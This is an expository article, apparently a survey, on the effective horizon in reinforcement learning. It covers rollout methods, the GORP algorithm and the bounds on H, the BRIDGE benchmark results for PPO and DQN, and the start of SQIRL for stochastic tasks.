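# Nominal and effective planning horizon in reinforcement learning tasks

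## The view that short lookahead suffices

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts step by step in an environment and looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that earns the highest total reward. If an episode lasts T steps (the nominal horizon) and offers A actions at each step, there are A^T possible action sequences. With three actions and fifty steps, that is about 7 × 10^23, too many to search. On the view described here, many tasks don't require such a search. The agent can compare just the next action or two, provided it has a usable estimate of the value of each resulting situation. The estimate can be crude. In the extreme case, it is the average score from playing at random to the end of the episode many times.

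### Backgammon, sparse trees and Newton's method

The idea is older than deep learning. Galperin (1994) introduced Monte-Carlo "rollouts" to improve a backgammon program's decisions during play, and Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, reported how well they work. The method starts from a "base player", which can be any program that chooses moves. At a given position, it tries each legal move, has the base player finish the game for both sides thousands of times with new dice rolls, and makes the move with the best average outcome. Tesauro and Galperin measured the gain by comparing the players' expected loss in points per move on about 800 test positions.

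| Base player | Loss alone | Loss with rollouts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Linear network, about human-beginner level | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Linear network, weak intermediate level | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Linear network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 times |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, rollouts cut off after 7 steps | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 times |

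TD-Gammon was Tesauro's neural-network program, trained by playing against itself. It was too slow to finish thousands of games per move, so the rollouts in the last row stop after seven steps and use the network's estimate of the position instead of the game's result. Tesauro and Galperin estimated the best human players at 0.005 to 0.006 on the same scale. They warned that the last row may overstate the program's performance, because the same network had produced the grades.

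Every base player improved, and the size of the gains surprised the researchers, since theory guarantees an improvement but not its size. The first row matters most here. Rollouts with wholly random play removed 60 per cent of the error, so they carry real information about which move is better. That is not enough in backgammon, where the remaining loss of 0.131 per move is still about twice that of the beginner-level network with no rollouts. Whether random play is good enough therefore depends on the task.

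Rollouts also make computation grow linearly with depth instead of exponentially. A full search tree takes work proportional to B^D, where B is the number of moves per turn and D is the depth, whereas rollouts need about N · B · D steps, where N is the number of games per move. However, N can be large. Good and slightly worse backgammon moves often differ by about 0.01 points, and Tesauro and Galperin estimated that telling them apart takes 10,000 games or more per candidate move.

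*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) takes a theoretical approach to planning in tasks with too many states to list. Its planner needs only a simulator that returns a random next state and a reward for any state and action. From the current state, the planner draws C sample outcomes for each action, then repeats this from every outcome down to depth D. It assigns a value of zero at the bottom of the tree and works back up, averaging over outcomes and taking the maximum over actions. The action it chooses at the current state is provably near-optimal. The computation grows as (A · C)^D, where A is the number of actions, and does not depend on the number of states.

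The main weakness is the depth of the tree. Kearns and colleagues discount rewards by a factor γ per step, so the tree must be deep enough that the rewards beyond it hardly count. With γ = 0.99, which gives a discount horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 100 steps, the tree needs about 230 levels to limit the remaining rewards to a tenth of the largest possible total. They prove that the exponential dependence on this depth is unavoidable without further assumptions. But the tree has to be this deep because it assigns a value of zero at its last level, which leaves out all later rewards. Replacing the zeros with an informative estimate might allow a much shallower tree.

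*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) uses Newton's method to explain why one step of lookahead can improve so much on a rough value estimate. The values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of a situation is the highest attainable sum of the next reward and the value of the situation that follows. The maximum makes this equation nonlinear. Each step of Newton's method replaces the curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the tangent's equation exactly. Here the guess is the rough estimate. Choosing the action that looks best one step ahead in every situation fixes the actions, which removes the maximum and leaves a linear equation, the tangent. Its exact solution is the true value of the one-step-lookahead policy. An agent that plays this policy has therefore taken one Newton step from its estimate, and near the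 solution such a step can turn a moderate error into a very small one.

In a rollout, the estimate is the value of an actual policy, so the step is one round of policy iteration and the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that lookahead of ℓ steps amounts to ℓ − 1 rounds of value iteration, each of which shrinks the error by the factor γ, followed by a single Newton step. Looking further ahead therefore improves the starting point for the Newton step.

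Newton's method is fast from a good initial guess, but *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) objects that there seems to be no general rule for choosing one, and that the evidence for rollouts is mainly experimental. This gap matters here because a random policy is about as bad a guess as one could make. Bertsekas also does not claim that shallow search is always enough. He reports the common belief that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, and similar chess engines owe their strength mainly to long lookahead and less to their trained evaluation. The Newton argument makes it plausible that short lookahead can suffice, but does not establish in which tasks it does, or for what estimates.

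### The GORP algorithm

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, started from the random policy because, in about two-thirds of the 155 benchmark tasks they examined, an agent plays optimally if it always takes the action with the highest random-policy value. This value is the average total reward that follows an action when every later action is random. To explain this finding, they devised a deliberately simple learning algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP). It has two settings, the lookahead depth k and the number of rollouts m, and requires a deterministic task that starts from the same state each time.

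1. Go through the steps of the episode in order, i = 1, 2, …, T, and settle one action in each round.
2. In round i, list every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
3. For each sequence, play m episodes from the start: first the i − 1 actions already settled, then the k actions of the sequence, then random actions to the end.
4. Average, over the m episodes, the reward collected from step i onward. This is the estimated value of the sequence.
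5. Find the sequence with the highest estimate, settle on its first action for step i, and throw the rest of the sequence away.
6. After round T, return the T settled actions.

With k = 1, GORP is Tesauro and Galperin's procedure with a random base player, applied by an agent that has no simulator. A backgammon program can set up any position, but GORP has to start every episode from the beginning and replay the settled actions to get back to step i. This works only because the same actions always lead to the same state in a deterministic task. GORP produces an open-loop policy, a sequence of actions that ignores what the agent observes. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, identify the reliance on replay and the open-loop policy as the obstacles to using GORP where transitions are random.

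Step 5 resembles how a person plans a route through an unfamiliar town, deciding again at each corner. The discarded actions are still useful, because comparing them shows whether the first action is good or bad.

### From the algorithm to a measure of difficulty

When does GORP find the best policy? With unlimited rollouts the answer depends on k alone. Write Q_1(s, a) for the random-policy value of action a in state s. One round of value iteration turns it into

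Q_2(s, a) = R(s, a) + max over a′ of Q_1(s′, a′),

where R is the immediate reward and s′ the state to which a leads. In words, the agent chooses the next action well and plays randomly only after that. Further rounds give Q_3, Q_4 and so on. Laidlaw and colleagues call a task k-QVI-solvable (for "Q-value iteration") if every policy that always takes an action with the highest Q_k is optimal. The link to GORP is direct, because Q_k(s, a) equals the average reward of the best k-action sequence that begins with a and continues at random. GORP at depth k estimates exactly this quantity by sampling.

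Every task with episodes of T steps is T-QVI-solvable. The random policy's values are already exact at the last step because no further actions follow, and each round of value iteration makes the values exact one step earlier. The interesting tasks are those that are k-QVI-solvable for a small k.

The other half of the difficulty is sampling noise, which m has to overcome. GORP plays T rounds, tries A^k sequences in each, and spends m episodes of T steps on every sequence. It therefore takes T² · A^k · m steps in the environment. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the same cost can be written T² · A^(k + log_A m), and the exponent serves as the definition. Let m_k be the smallest number of rollouts with which GORP at depth k returns an optimal policy with probability at least one half, or infinity if no number is enough. Then

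H_k = k + log_A m_k,

and the effective horizon H is the smallest H_k over all depths. GORP with the best settings needs T² · A^H steps.

The logarithm puts lookahead depth and the number of rollouts on the same scale. With three actions, tripling the rollouts counts the same as looking one step further ahead, so k = 1 with 81 rollouts and k = 5 with a single rollout both give 5. A task with a lookahead depth of 1 can therefore still have a large effective horizon if random play gives nearly the same returns after the good action as after the bad one. H never exceeds T, because GORP with k = T and m = 1 tries every action sequence.

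The effective horizon, H, gets its name from a comparison with the worst case. An agent that knows nothing about a deterministic task can solve it in T · A^T/2 steps by trying half of all action sequences, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there are tasks on which it can do practically no better. The exponent of A in that formula is the nominal horizon, T, whereas in the number of steps GORP needs, the exponent is H and T appears only as a square. If H is 3 and T is 200, GORP's computation takes a morning, while trying half of all action sequences is impossible.

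Few people would train an agent with GORP, so Laidlaw and colleagues also analyse two variants that are closer to common algorithms. One resembles policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which make an action more likely when it has turned out well. The other resembles DQN, which trains a neural network to predict the value of each action. They prove limits on the number of steps each variant needs that are close to GORP's, although for the policy-gradient variant only where k = 1 suffices. They also show that for any algorithm and any H up to T, there is a task with effective horizon at most H on which the algorithm needs roughly T² · A^H/(2H) steps, so no algorithm can beat the measure on every task. Both variants are still simplified relatives of PPO and DQN, and the case that H describes the real algorithms rests on experiments.

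### Bounding H through the gap

The definition gives no way to compute H short of running GORP over and over. Theorem 5.4 of the same paper supplies a bound from the values themselves. For a k-QVI-solvable task without negative rewards,

H_k ≤ k + max log_A [ Q_k(s, a) · V(s) / Δ_k(s)² ] + log_A [ 6 ln(2T · A^k) ].

Here V(s) is the highest total reward attainable from s, and the gap Δ_k(s) is the difference in Q_k between the best action and the next best. The maximum runs over all actions and over all states that an optimal policy might visit.

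The first term is the effort of comparing sequences exhaustively. The fraction in the second term is a ratio of noise to signal. Each rollout returns a number between 0 and V(s) with an average of at most the largest Q_k(s, a), so its variance is at most the product of V(s) and that largest Q_k(s, a). Averaging over m rollouts divides the variance by m. To detect a difference of Δ, the agent needs the typical error of the average to be below Δ, which takes about variance/Δ² rollouts, so halving Δ quadruples the number of rollouts. Tesauro and Galperin encountered the same square law in backgammon, where outcomes vary by about one point and good moves differ by 0.01, so telling them apart takes 1/0.01², or 10,000, games.

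The last term accounts for the extra rollouts needed to make errors unlikely. GORP makes up to A^k comparisons in each of T rounds, and a single wrong one can ruin the policy. If each comparison fails with probability at most 1/(2T · A^k), the probability that any of them fails is at most one half. Bernstein's inequality, an exponential tail bound, shows that meeting this requirement increases the number of rollouts by only a logarithmic factor, which the second logarithm shrinks further.

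The bound is often far too high. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that it depends on the worst state on any optimal path, including states with tiny gaps that GORP almost never reaches, and that the tail inequality is loose when few rollouts are needed. One of their examples is an empty five-by-five grid in which the agent can turn left, turn right or go forward and earns 1 for reaching a marked square. For tasks of this type, with a single reward for reaching a goal, they prove that k = 1 always suffices and that H is at most 1 + log_A [ln(2T)/p], where p is the smallest chance that random play still reaches the goal after any action that leaves it reachable. In the grid, p is about 0.0014 and T is 100, so the formula gives 8.5. A more careful numerical calculation, based on GORP's probability of error at each state, gives 1.64.

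### Two small trees

The definitions are easiest to follow in tasks small enough to solve by hand. One such task has ten steps and two actions, one right and one wrong at each step. Each right action earns 1 point until the first mistake, after which no action earns any. Only one of the 1,024 possible action sequences earns the full 10 points.

Suppose the agent takes the right first action and then plays at random. It has 1 point for certain, a second with probability 1/2, a third with probability 1/4, and so on, which adds up to

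1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512 ≈ 1.998.

After the wrong first action the sum is 0. Under the random policy, the right action has a much higher value than the wrong one, and the same holds at every later step, so the task is 1-QVI-solvable. One rollout per action is enough to identify the right action, because any rollout through it earns at least 1 and any rollout through the wrong one earns 0. Hence k = 1, m = 1 and H = 1, and GORP solves the task in 10² · 2 = 200 steps, where exhaustive search would need about 5,000. If the task lasts a thousand steps instead of ten, H is still 1 and GORP needs two million steps, while the number of action sequences exceeds 10^300.

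If all the payments are moved to the end, the agent receives no reward until step 10, when it receives the full sum. The two actions at the first step still have values of 1.998 and 0, since the timing of the payments does not change their total. At later steps, the sum already earned adds equally to the values of both actions, so it does not affect the comparison, and H remains 1. An agent that looks one step ahead thus solves a task whose only reward is ten steps away, or even a thousand, because its rollouts run to the end of the task.

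Delaying payment worsens the bound more than it worsens H. In the original tree the fraction is largest at the first step, where it equals 10/1.998, about 5, and the theorem gives H ≤ 7.8. With delayed payment, the sums already earned enter the numerator, so the fraction reaches 10 · 10/1² = 100 at the last step and the bound rises to 12.1, which is more than the nominal horizon. The bound becomes useful again in longer trees because it grows only with the logarithm of T in both versions. No rearrangement of payments helps in the sparse version of the tree, where only the complete sequence of right actions earns anything and H goes back up to about T.

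An agent that relies on values computed under random play can also choose the wrong action. Suppose it has three actions. The first gives a certain reward of 0.4, the second gives nothing, and the third leads to another choice among three actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the others nothing. The best plan is to take the third action and earn 1. Under random play, however, the third action is worth only 1/3, because the agent picks the rewarding action one time in three. An agent that follows the random-policy values therefore takes the first action and earns 0.4.

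One round of value iteration fixes this. At k = 2 the agent takes the best second action instead of averaging over all of them, so Q_2 is 1 for the third action and 0.4 for the first. GORP tries each of the nine two-step sequences once and observes the return of 1 directly, which gives H_2 = 2. The whole task is two steps long, so the shorter lookahead saves nothing here, but k = 2 would still be enough if a hundred idle steps followed. The required depth depends on how long the agent must choose well before random play gives the right ranking, and deeper traps of the same kind can raise it to T.

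The example also shows that GORP can meet the definition because its estimates are inaccurate. With k = 1 and exactly two rollouts per action, GORP finds the rewarded branch at least once with probability 5/9. The average for the third action is then at least 0.5, which exceeds 0.4, and GORP goes on to solve the task. The definition requires only a success probability of one half, so m_1 = 2 and H is strictly 1 + log_3 2, about 1.63. With three rollouts the probability of success falls to 7/27, and it approaches zero as the number of rollouts grows. k-QVI-solvability depends on the exact values, so sampling error cannot affect it.

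### Freeway

Laidlaw and colleagues analyze the opening of Freeway, an Atari game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. They consider the first 50 decisions, made at two per second with three actions available each time. Acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal at every step, so k = 1. The bound on the effective horizon H is largest at step 10, where the values give H ≤ 10.2, compared with a nominal horizon of 50.

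In the formula, the effective horizon of 10.2 is the sum of 1 for depth, about 3.2 for the extra rollouts that make errors unlikely, and about 6 for the ratio of noise to signal. The last two terms together correspond to about 25,000 rollouts per action, so almost all of this task's effective horizon comes from sampling rather than lookahead.

The bound T² · A^H predicts that the task takes about 180 million steps. PPO and DQN each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million, so the bound is more than a hundred times too high. The worst-case formula gives about 10^25 steps, which is too high by nineteen orders of magnitude. Even with its hundredfold error, T² · A^H implies that the game is feasible to solve, whereas the worst-case formula implies that it is not.

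### The effective planning window

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning In Continuous State Spaces* (Malik, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) is an older proposal that also replaces the nominal horizon with something shorter, confusingly named the "effective planning window". Roughly, a task satisfies the paper's condition if the agent never needs to plan more than C steps ahead, where C is much smaller than the horizon. The condition is meant for games with failure states. In Pong, for example, the agent fails once the ball has passed its paddle, and in Skiing it fails once the skier has missed a gate. The agent earns 1 if it reaches the end without failing and 0 otherwise, and planning C steps ahead is enough to avoid failure. Under this condition, the paper gives an algorithm that needs a number of episodes only polynomial in the horizon. Unlike GORP, the algorithm handles random transitions.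 It also works with neural-network policies.

The argument assumes that each episode either succeeds completely or fails. Malik and colleagues argue that many Atari games meet this assumption if one redefines the reward, for instance by counting a run as failed when its score falls behind a set pace. Laidlaw and colleagues reply that the assumption does not really hold in any of their 155 tasks. Both claims can be true because they concern different reward functions. Malik and colleagues change the goal from getting the highest score to scoring above a threshold.

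To compare the two ideas on equal terms, Laidlaw and colleagues redefined the window for ordinary rewards. Their W is the smallest number of steps for which an agent plays optimally by maximizing its total reward over the next W steps and ignoring everything later. The corresponding algorithm has complexity T² · A^W, the same form as GORP's. The two algorithms differ only at the edge of the search, where the one based on W assigns a value of zero, as Kearns and colleagues did, and GORP assigns the average of its rollouts.

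In the ten-step tree with immediate payment, the two measures agree because the next reward alone identifies the right action, so W = 1. If the payments come at the end instead, W rises to 10 while H stays at 1. The agent with a window sees only zeros until its window reaches the last step, so it needs as much computation as trying every sequence. However, rollouts add noise and include later rewards that can favour the wrong action, as in the three-action example. Even so, H was lower than W in 82 per cent of the benchmark tasks.

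## Measurements on 155 benchmark tasks

Finding out whether k and H are small in tasks that researchers use requires the exact value of every action in every state, under both random and optimal play. For most benchmark games, nobody had counted the states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic tasks with a complete table of states, transitions and rewards for each. They trained PPO and DQN on all 155 tasks and compared the training times with H and with older measures of difficulty.

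### Building the tables

The dataset has 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid. Procgen is a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. MiniGrid is a set of puzzles in which an agent moves through rooms on a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. The tasks allow 3 to 18 actions per step, last 10 to 200 steps and have between a few dozen and tens of millions of states.

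To tabulate a task, a program keeps a queue of states, which at first holds only the starting state. Worker threads take a state from the queue, set the game to it, try an action that no thread has tried there, and record the reward and the next state. They stop when no untried action remains. The program then merges states that have the same screen, the same rewards and the same successors. One state of the Atari simulator takes 10 to 12 kilobytes, so 100 million would fill more than a terabyte uncompressed. The slowest tasks took about five days to construct and analyse.

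Full Atari games have far too many states for this analysis, so Laidlaw and colleagues shortened them. In most of the Atari tasks, the agent acts twice per second, holding each action for 30 frames, and the game stops after a fixed number of decisions or at the first lost life. A ten-step task is five seconds of play. They tried each game at several lengths and kept every version with no more than 100 million states, which is why Breakout and Freeway each appear eight times. They shortened the Procgen levels by the same rule. The MiniGrid puzzles all last 100 steps.

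PPO and DQN each ran for up to five million steps per task, with five random seeds and two values of the setting that mattered most for that algorithm. Training time is the number of steps until the policy earns the highest possible total reward in a test episode, taken as the median over the seeds for the better of the two settings. PPO also counts as successful if more than half of its recent training episodes are optimal. A policy one point short of the maximum counts as a failure. PPO solved 95 of the 155 tasks, DQN solved 117, and at least one of them solved 119.

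### Where random play gives the right ranking

The central result compares whether k = 1 is enough for a task, meaning that greedy play on random-policy values is optimal, with whether PPO solves that task.

| | PPO solves the task | PPO fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy play on random-policy values is optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| It is not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |

PPO solves 77 per cent of the tasks in the top row and 29 per cent of those in the bottom row. In the 15 tasks that PPO solves even though k = 1 is not enough, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a few steps of lookahead combined with the random-policy values also give an optimal policy. They suggest that, at least on these tasks, modern algorithms do little more than act greedily on random-policy values.

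The table alone can't establish that, because it shows only that the same tasks tend to be easy for both methods. GORP provides more direct evidence, since it needs fewer steps than DQN to find an optimal policy in more than half of the tasks.

The figure of 104 out of 155 also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Each of the 33 MiniGrid tasks has a single reward for reaching a goal, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved that k = 1 always suffices for such tasks, because random play can reach the goal only after an action that keeps it within reach. They list k = 1 for 42 of the 55 Procgen levels, which leaves 29 of the 67 Atari tasks. The share of tasks with k = 1 falls from 67 to 58 per cent without MiniGrid and is 43 per cent among the Atari tasks alone, so "most benchmarks" fairly describes the whole dataset but not the Atari games.

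A correct ranking is also of little use if the values are too close to tell apart. The dataset includes a 15-step version of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for hard exploration, because ten steps are too few to earn any reward and twenty produce too many states. Here k is 1 but the bound on H is 8.2, which with 18 actions corresponds to about a billion rollouts per action. For MultiRoom-N6, a MiniGrid puzzle with six rooms, k is again 1 and the bound is 24.8, or more than 10^18 rollouts per action. Tasks like these show how PPO can fail even when k = 1.

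### Required depth in longer games

Of the 51 tasks that need k greater than 1, about half need k between 2 and 5, and about 15 need k above 10. Laidlaw and colleagues write that nearly all the tasks are solvable at very small k. This is true of roughly five in six tasks on their list, if "very small" means 5 or less. Even a small k can span much of a short task. The ten-step version of Skiing needs k = 8, and one ten-step level of the Procgen game BigFish needs k = 9.

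The same list contains a less favourable result, which the study's main text doesn't discuss. Several games appear at more than one length, so the list shows how the results for a single game change as the nominal horizon grows. Each cell below gives k and then the upper bound on H.

| Steps (T) | Pong | Breakout | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1; 3.2 | 1; 5.4 | 1; 7.4 |
| 50 | 13; 19.6 | 3; 17.3 | 1; 8.1 |
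| 70 | 20; 28.1 | 40; 48.5 | 1; 9.1 |
| 100 | 42; 70.1 | 74; 87.0 | 39; 55.4 |
| 200 | – | 105; 114.9 | 3; 30.3 |

In the ten-step tree of the previous section, H stayed at 1 however long the task became. In Pong and Breakout, the required depth is 1 at twenty steps, but at a hundred steps it reaches 42 in Pong and 74 in Breakout. Of the nine Atari tasks that last 70 steps or more, only Freeway has k = 1, and seven need a depth of at least 20. The other long tasks with k = 1 are the MiniGrid puzzles and one Procgen maze. The low values for five or ten seconds of an Atari game are therefore poor evidence about the whole game.

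The list doesn't show how many points a smaller k would lose, so it is unclear how strongly these results count against the view that short lookahead suffices. The criterion is strict, ruling out any k for which greedy play on Q_k can make even one mistake that loses a single point. A longer game has more chances for such a mistake, so k can rise even where shallow lookahead earns nearly the full score. Freeway gives some support for this, since its k drops from 39 to 3 when the game doubles in length, which would be unlikely if k measured how much planning the game requires.

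In Pong, the planning window W is a better guide than H. W is 25 steps in the 50-, 70- and 100-step versions, so an agent that ignores everything after the next 25 steps plays optimally in all three. The bound on H rises from 19.6 to 70.1 across these versions, possibly because a random player loses most of the later points. The random-policy value may then be higher for an action that prolongs the current rally than for one that wins it.

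### Predicting training time

To see whether H describes PPO and DQN, Laidlaw and colleagues computed the bound T² · A^H for every task and compared it with the number of steps each algorithm took. They did the same with four other bounds:

- the worst-case formula, which uses only T and A;
- the covering length, which is the number of episodes that random play needs for an even chance of trying every action in every state;
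- the planning-window bound, T² · A^W;
- a bound for algorithms that deliberately seek out untried actions, equal to the number of states times A times T.

They used four measures of fit. The rank correlation, computed only on tasks the algorithm solved, is 1 if the bound orders the tasks exactly by training time and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median error factor is the median ratio between the bound and the training time, with the larger divided by the smaller. The last two measure how well the bound predicts whether the algorithm solves a task within five million steps. The AUROC is the probability that the bound is lower for a randomly chosen solved task than for a randomly chosen unsolved one, and the accuracy is the share of correct predictions at the best cut-off. Each cell gives the figure for PPO, then the figure for DQN.

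| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median error factor | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24; 0.15 | 7.2 × 10^10; 5.5 × 10^10 | 0.57; 0.67 | 0.63; 0.76 |
| Covering length | 0.35; 0.27 | 6.3 × 10^6; 3.9 × 10^6 | 0.78; 0.86 | 0.72; 0.85 |
| Planning window | 0.69; 0.58 | 110,000; 80,000 | 0.78; 0.88 | 0.75; 0.85 |
| Deliberate exploration | 0.26; 0.31 | 20; 31 | 0.68; 0.67 | 0.67; 0.77 |
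| Effective horizon | 0.81; 0.74 | 31; 67 | 0.92; 0.92 | 0.86; 0.86 |
| The other deep algorithm | 0.77; 0.77 | 2.3; 2.3 | 0.84; 0.86 | 0.85; 0.99 |
| GORP's actual training time | 0.79; 0.65 | 7.3; 11 | 0.77; 0.80 | 0.82; 0.94 |

The rank correlations are the best evidence in the study. A bound derived from GORP, without any neural network, ranks the tasks by PPO's training time about as well as running DQN does (0.81 against 0.77). Length and number of actions can't explain this on their own, because the worst-case formula contains both and reaches only 0.24. Among the other bounds, those based on the planning window correlate best (0.69), but they are typically wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand.

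The effective horizon's lead is smaller on the other measures. For PPO, the bound for deliberate exploration has a lower median error than the effective horizon, 20 against 31, although it orders the tasks badly. PPO solved 61 per cent of the tasks, so always predicting success would be right 61 per cent of the time, and the effective horizon's 86 per cent accuracy is a large improvement. DQN solved 75 per cent, and for it the effective horizon is only one percentage point more accurate than the planning window and the covering length. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each cut-off using the same tasks they scored it on, which inflates the accuracy of every predictor.

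The 155 tasks provide fewer than 155 independent observations, because four games (Breakout, Freeway, Pong and Atlantis) supply 28 of the 67 Atari tasks. The training times also depend on the algorithms' settings. Both algorithms ran without discounting on Atari and Procgen, but they did so much worse that way on MiniGrid that Laidlaw and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 there. Each failure in the table therefore applies only to the settings used, and more tuning might have turned some failures into successes.

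### Changing the reward or the starting policy

If H determines a task's difficulty, changing the task to lower H should shorten training by a predictable amount. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress. The designer gives each state a score, and the agent receives the change in score at every step. The three scores were closeness to the goal (ignoring walls), the number of open doors and the number of objects the agent had picked up. Laidlaw and colleagues applied them separately and in combination to the 33 MiniGrid puzzles, producing 77 variants. For the variants that an algorithm solved both with and without shaping, they compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change.

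| Predictor | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Median error factor, PPO | Median error factor, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Planning window | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Bounds that ignore rewards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

H has some success in ranking which puzzles gain most from shaping, but it greatly exaggerates the gains, so these numbers don't support Laidlaw and colleagues' description of the predictions as accurate. For DQN, the planning window has twice the correlation that H has. The bounds in the last row ignore rewards and therefore always predict no change, so their error factor is the size of the actual change. Shaping altered the training time by a factor of 1.3 or less in half of the PPO cases, and by 1.9 or less in half of the DQN cases. Forecasts based on H were typically off by more than that.

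The other test replaces the random rollouts with rollouts from a better policy, which GORP allows, much as Tesauro and Galperin used stronger base players in backgammon. For 82 Atari and Procgen tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from a pretrained network. For Atari they trained it to imitate recordings of human players, and for Procgen they trained it on 500 other levels for 25 million steps. They then recalculated H with this policy in place of the random one and report that the new values accurately predict how much the starting policy changes PPO's training time. The worst-case formula, the planning window and the exploration bound don't depend on the starting policy, so they can't predict any change. The covering length does, but its predictions were far off.

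H therefore depends on both the task and the rollout policy. The same game can have a long effective horizon for a beginner and a short one for an agent with relevant experience, while its nominal horizon stays the same.

### Full-length Atari games

Nobody can tabulate a complete Atari game, so H is unknown there. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared GORP with PPO and DQN on the seven games from DeepMind's first DQN paper. The games ran at their usual 15 decisions per second and could last 27,000 steps, or half an hour. They were still deterministic and ended with the first lost life. PPO and DQN trained for 50 million steps. GORP looked only one step ahead, with the number of rollouts tuned for each game.

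GORP did better than both deep algorithms in two of the games and better than one of them in three more. This is a strong result for a method that learns a fixed list of actions and makes no use of the screen. It also fits the milder reading of the Pong and Breakout results above, that one-step lookahead may fall short of the optimum in a long game and still score as well as PPO or DQN, which may not reach the optimum either. But a comparison of scores in seven games is much weaker evidence than the tables, and the conditions suit GORP, because a memorised sequence works every time when there is a single life and no randomness.

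### What the dataset leaves out

The theory fails most clearly when an agent generalises, using in one situation what it learned in another. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate from the effective horizon that learning the 30-step version of Pong should take roughly 5 billion steps. (The bound of 14.9 in their task list would give far more, over 10^14.) GORP needed over 80 million steps, whereas PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. This is probably because a neural network learns once how to hit the ball and reuses the skill in every rally, while GORP has to work out each step afresh. H doesn't account for this reuse, so it should overstate the difficulty of any task that repeats the same skill many times, as long tasks often do.

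Laidlaw and colleagues chose deterministic tasks partly to keep generalisation out of the analysis. They argue that the choice is reasonable because many standard benchmarks are deterministic once the starting state is fixed. The follow-up study, covered in the next section, allows random transitions. The theory still does not cover tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints.

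The rules for selecting tasks also favour short horizons. Only games with few states could stay in the dataset at 100 or 200 steps, so the longest Atari tasks come from simple games like Pong and Breakout. Laidlaw and colleagues also dropped every task in which all action sequences earn the same total reward. This is sensible because such a task has nothing to learn, but it excludes any game whose first reward comes after the episode is cut off. Games with long-delayed rewards are the most likely to have long effective horizons.

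No one seems to have published an independent replication of these measurements by October 2026, although the materials are public. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) released about 25 gigabytes of tables and analysis results in *BRIDGE*. The instructions in PyPI's *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* cover every stage from enumerating a game to computing k, W and the bounds on H. An outside group could use them to measure how much reward an agent loses at each depth in the longer games.

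*The Effective Horizon Challenge*, by Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, is the closest thing to a fresh test, though its team overlaps with the original one. It assembles 43 tasks with much longer effective horizons than those of earlier benchmarks. The tasks otherwise look easy, with few states, short episodes, shaped rewards and no randomness. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them (19 per cent) and DQN in 12 (28 per cent), compared with 61 and 75 per cent in the original dataset. Because the team selected the tasks for their long effective horizons, these failures support H as a warning of difficulty even when states are few and episodes are short. They don't test whether a short effective horizon makes a long task easy.

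## Random transitions and neural networks

GORP returns a fixed list of actions, so the results on deterministic tasks may hold only for memorised sequences and not for agents that respond to what they observe. Sticky actions rule out simple memorisation because, at each step, the game repeats the previous action with a probability of 25 per cent, whatever the agent has chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues report that GORP solves 73 per cent of the 155 benchmark tasks in their deterministic form, but only 17 per cent (26 tasks) with sticky actions.

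This drop could mean that short lookahead with random-policy values fails when transitions are random, or only that GORP is the wrong way to compute those values. To find out which, Laidlaw and colleagues devised SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), which looks ahead in the same way but learns a policy that depends on the current state.

### From averages to regression

With sticky actions, GORP can't reliably return to a state by replaying the actions it has already chosen. A plan in which every action differs from the one before has about an 8 per cent chance of running as written for ten steps, and a 0.4 per cent chance for twenty. If the starting position is also random, the same state may never recur. Comparing fixed sequences of k actions also makes little sense, because the right second action depends on where the first one led. GORP's fixed list of actions still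 works where an accidental repeat does no harm, such as when the best plan is to hold down one button.

SQIRL uses regression instead of averaging. Each episode of random play supplies examples of a state, an action and the total reward that followed. SQIRL fits a function to these examples by least squares to estimate the average total reward that follows each state and action, which is the random-policy value. The function generalizes across similar states, so no state has to occur twice. The algorithm has the same two settings as GORP, k and m.

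1. Go through the steps of the episode in order, i = 1, 2, …, T, and settle a rule for choosing the action at step i in each round.
2. In round i, play m episodes from the start. Follow the rules already settled for the earlier steps, and act randomly from step i onward.
3. From each episode, take the state and action at step i + k − 1 and the total reward from there to the end. Fit a function to these examples. It estimates Q_1, the random-policy value, at that step.
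4. If k is greater than 1, work back to step i one step at a time. At each step, fit a new function whose target is the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value of any action in the next state. The last of these k − 1 fits estimates Q_k at step i.
5. Settle the rule for step i, which is to take the action with the highest estimate in whatever state the agent finds itself.
6. After round T, return the T rules.

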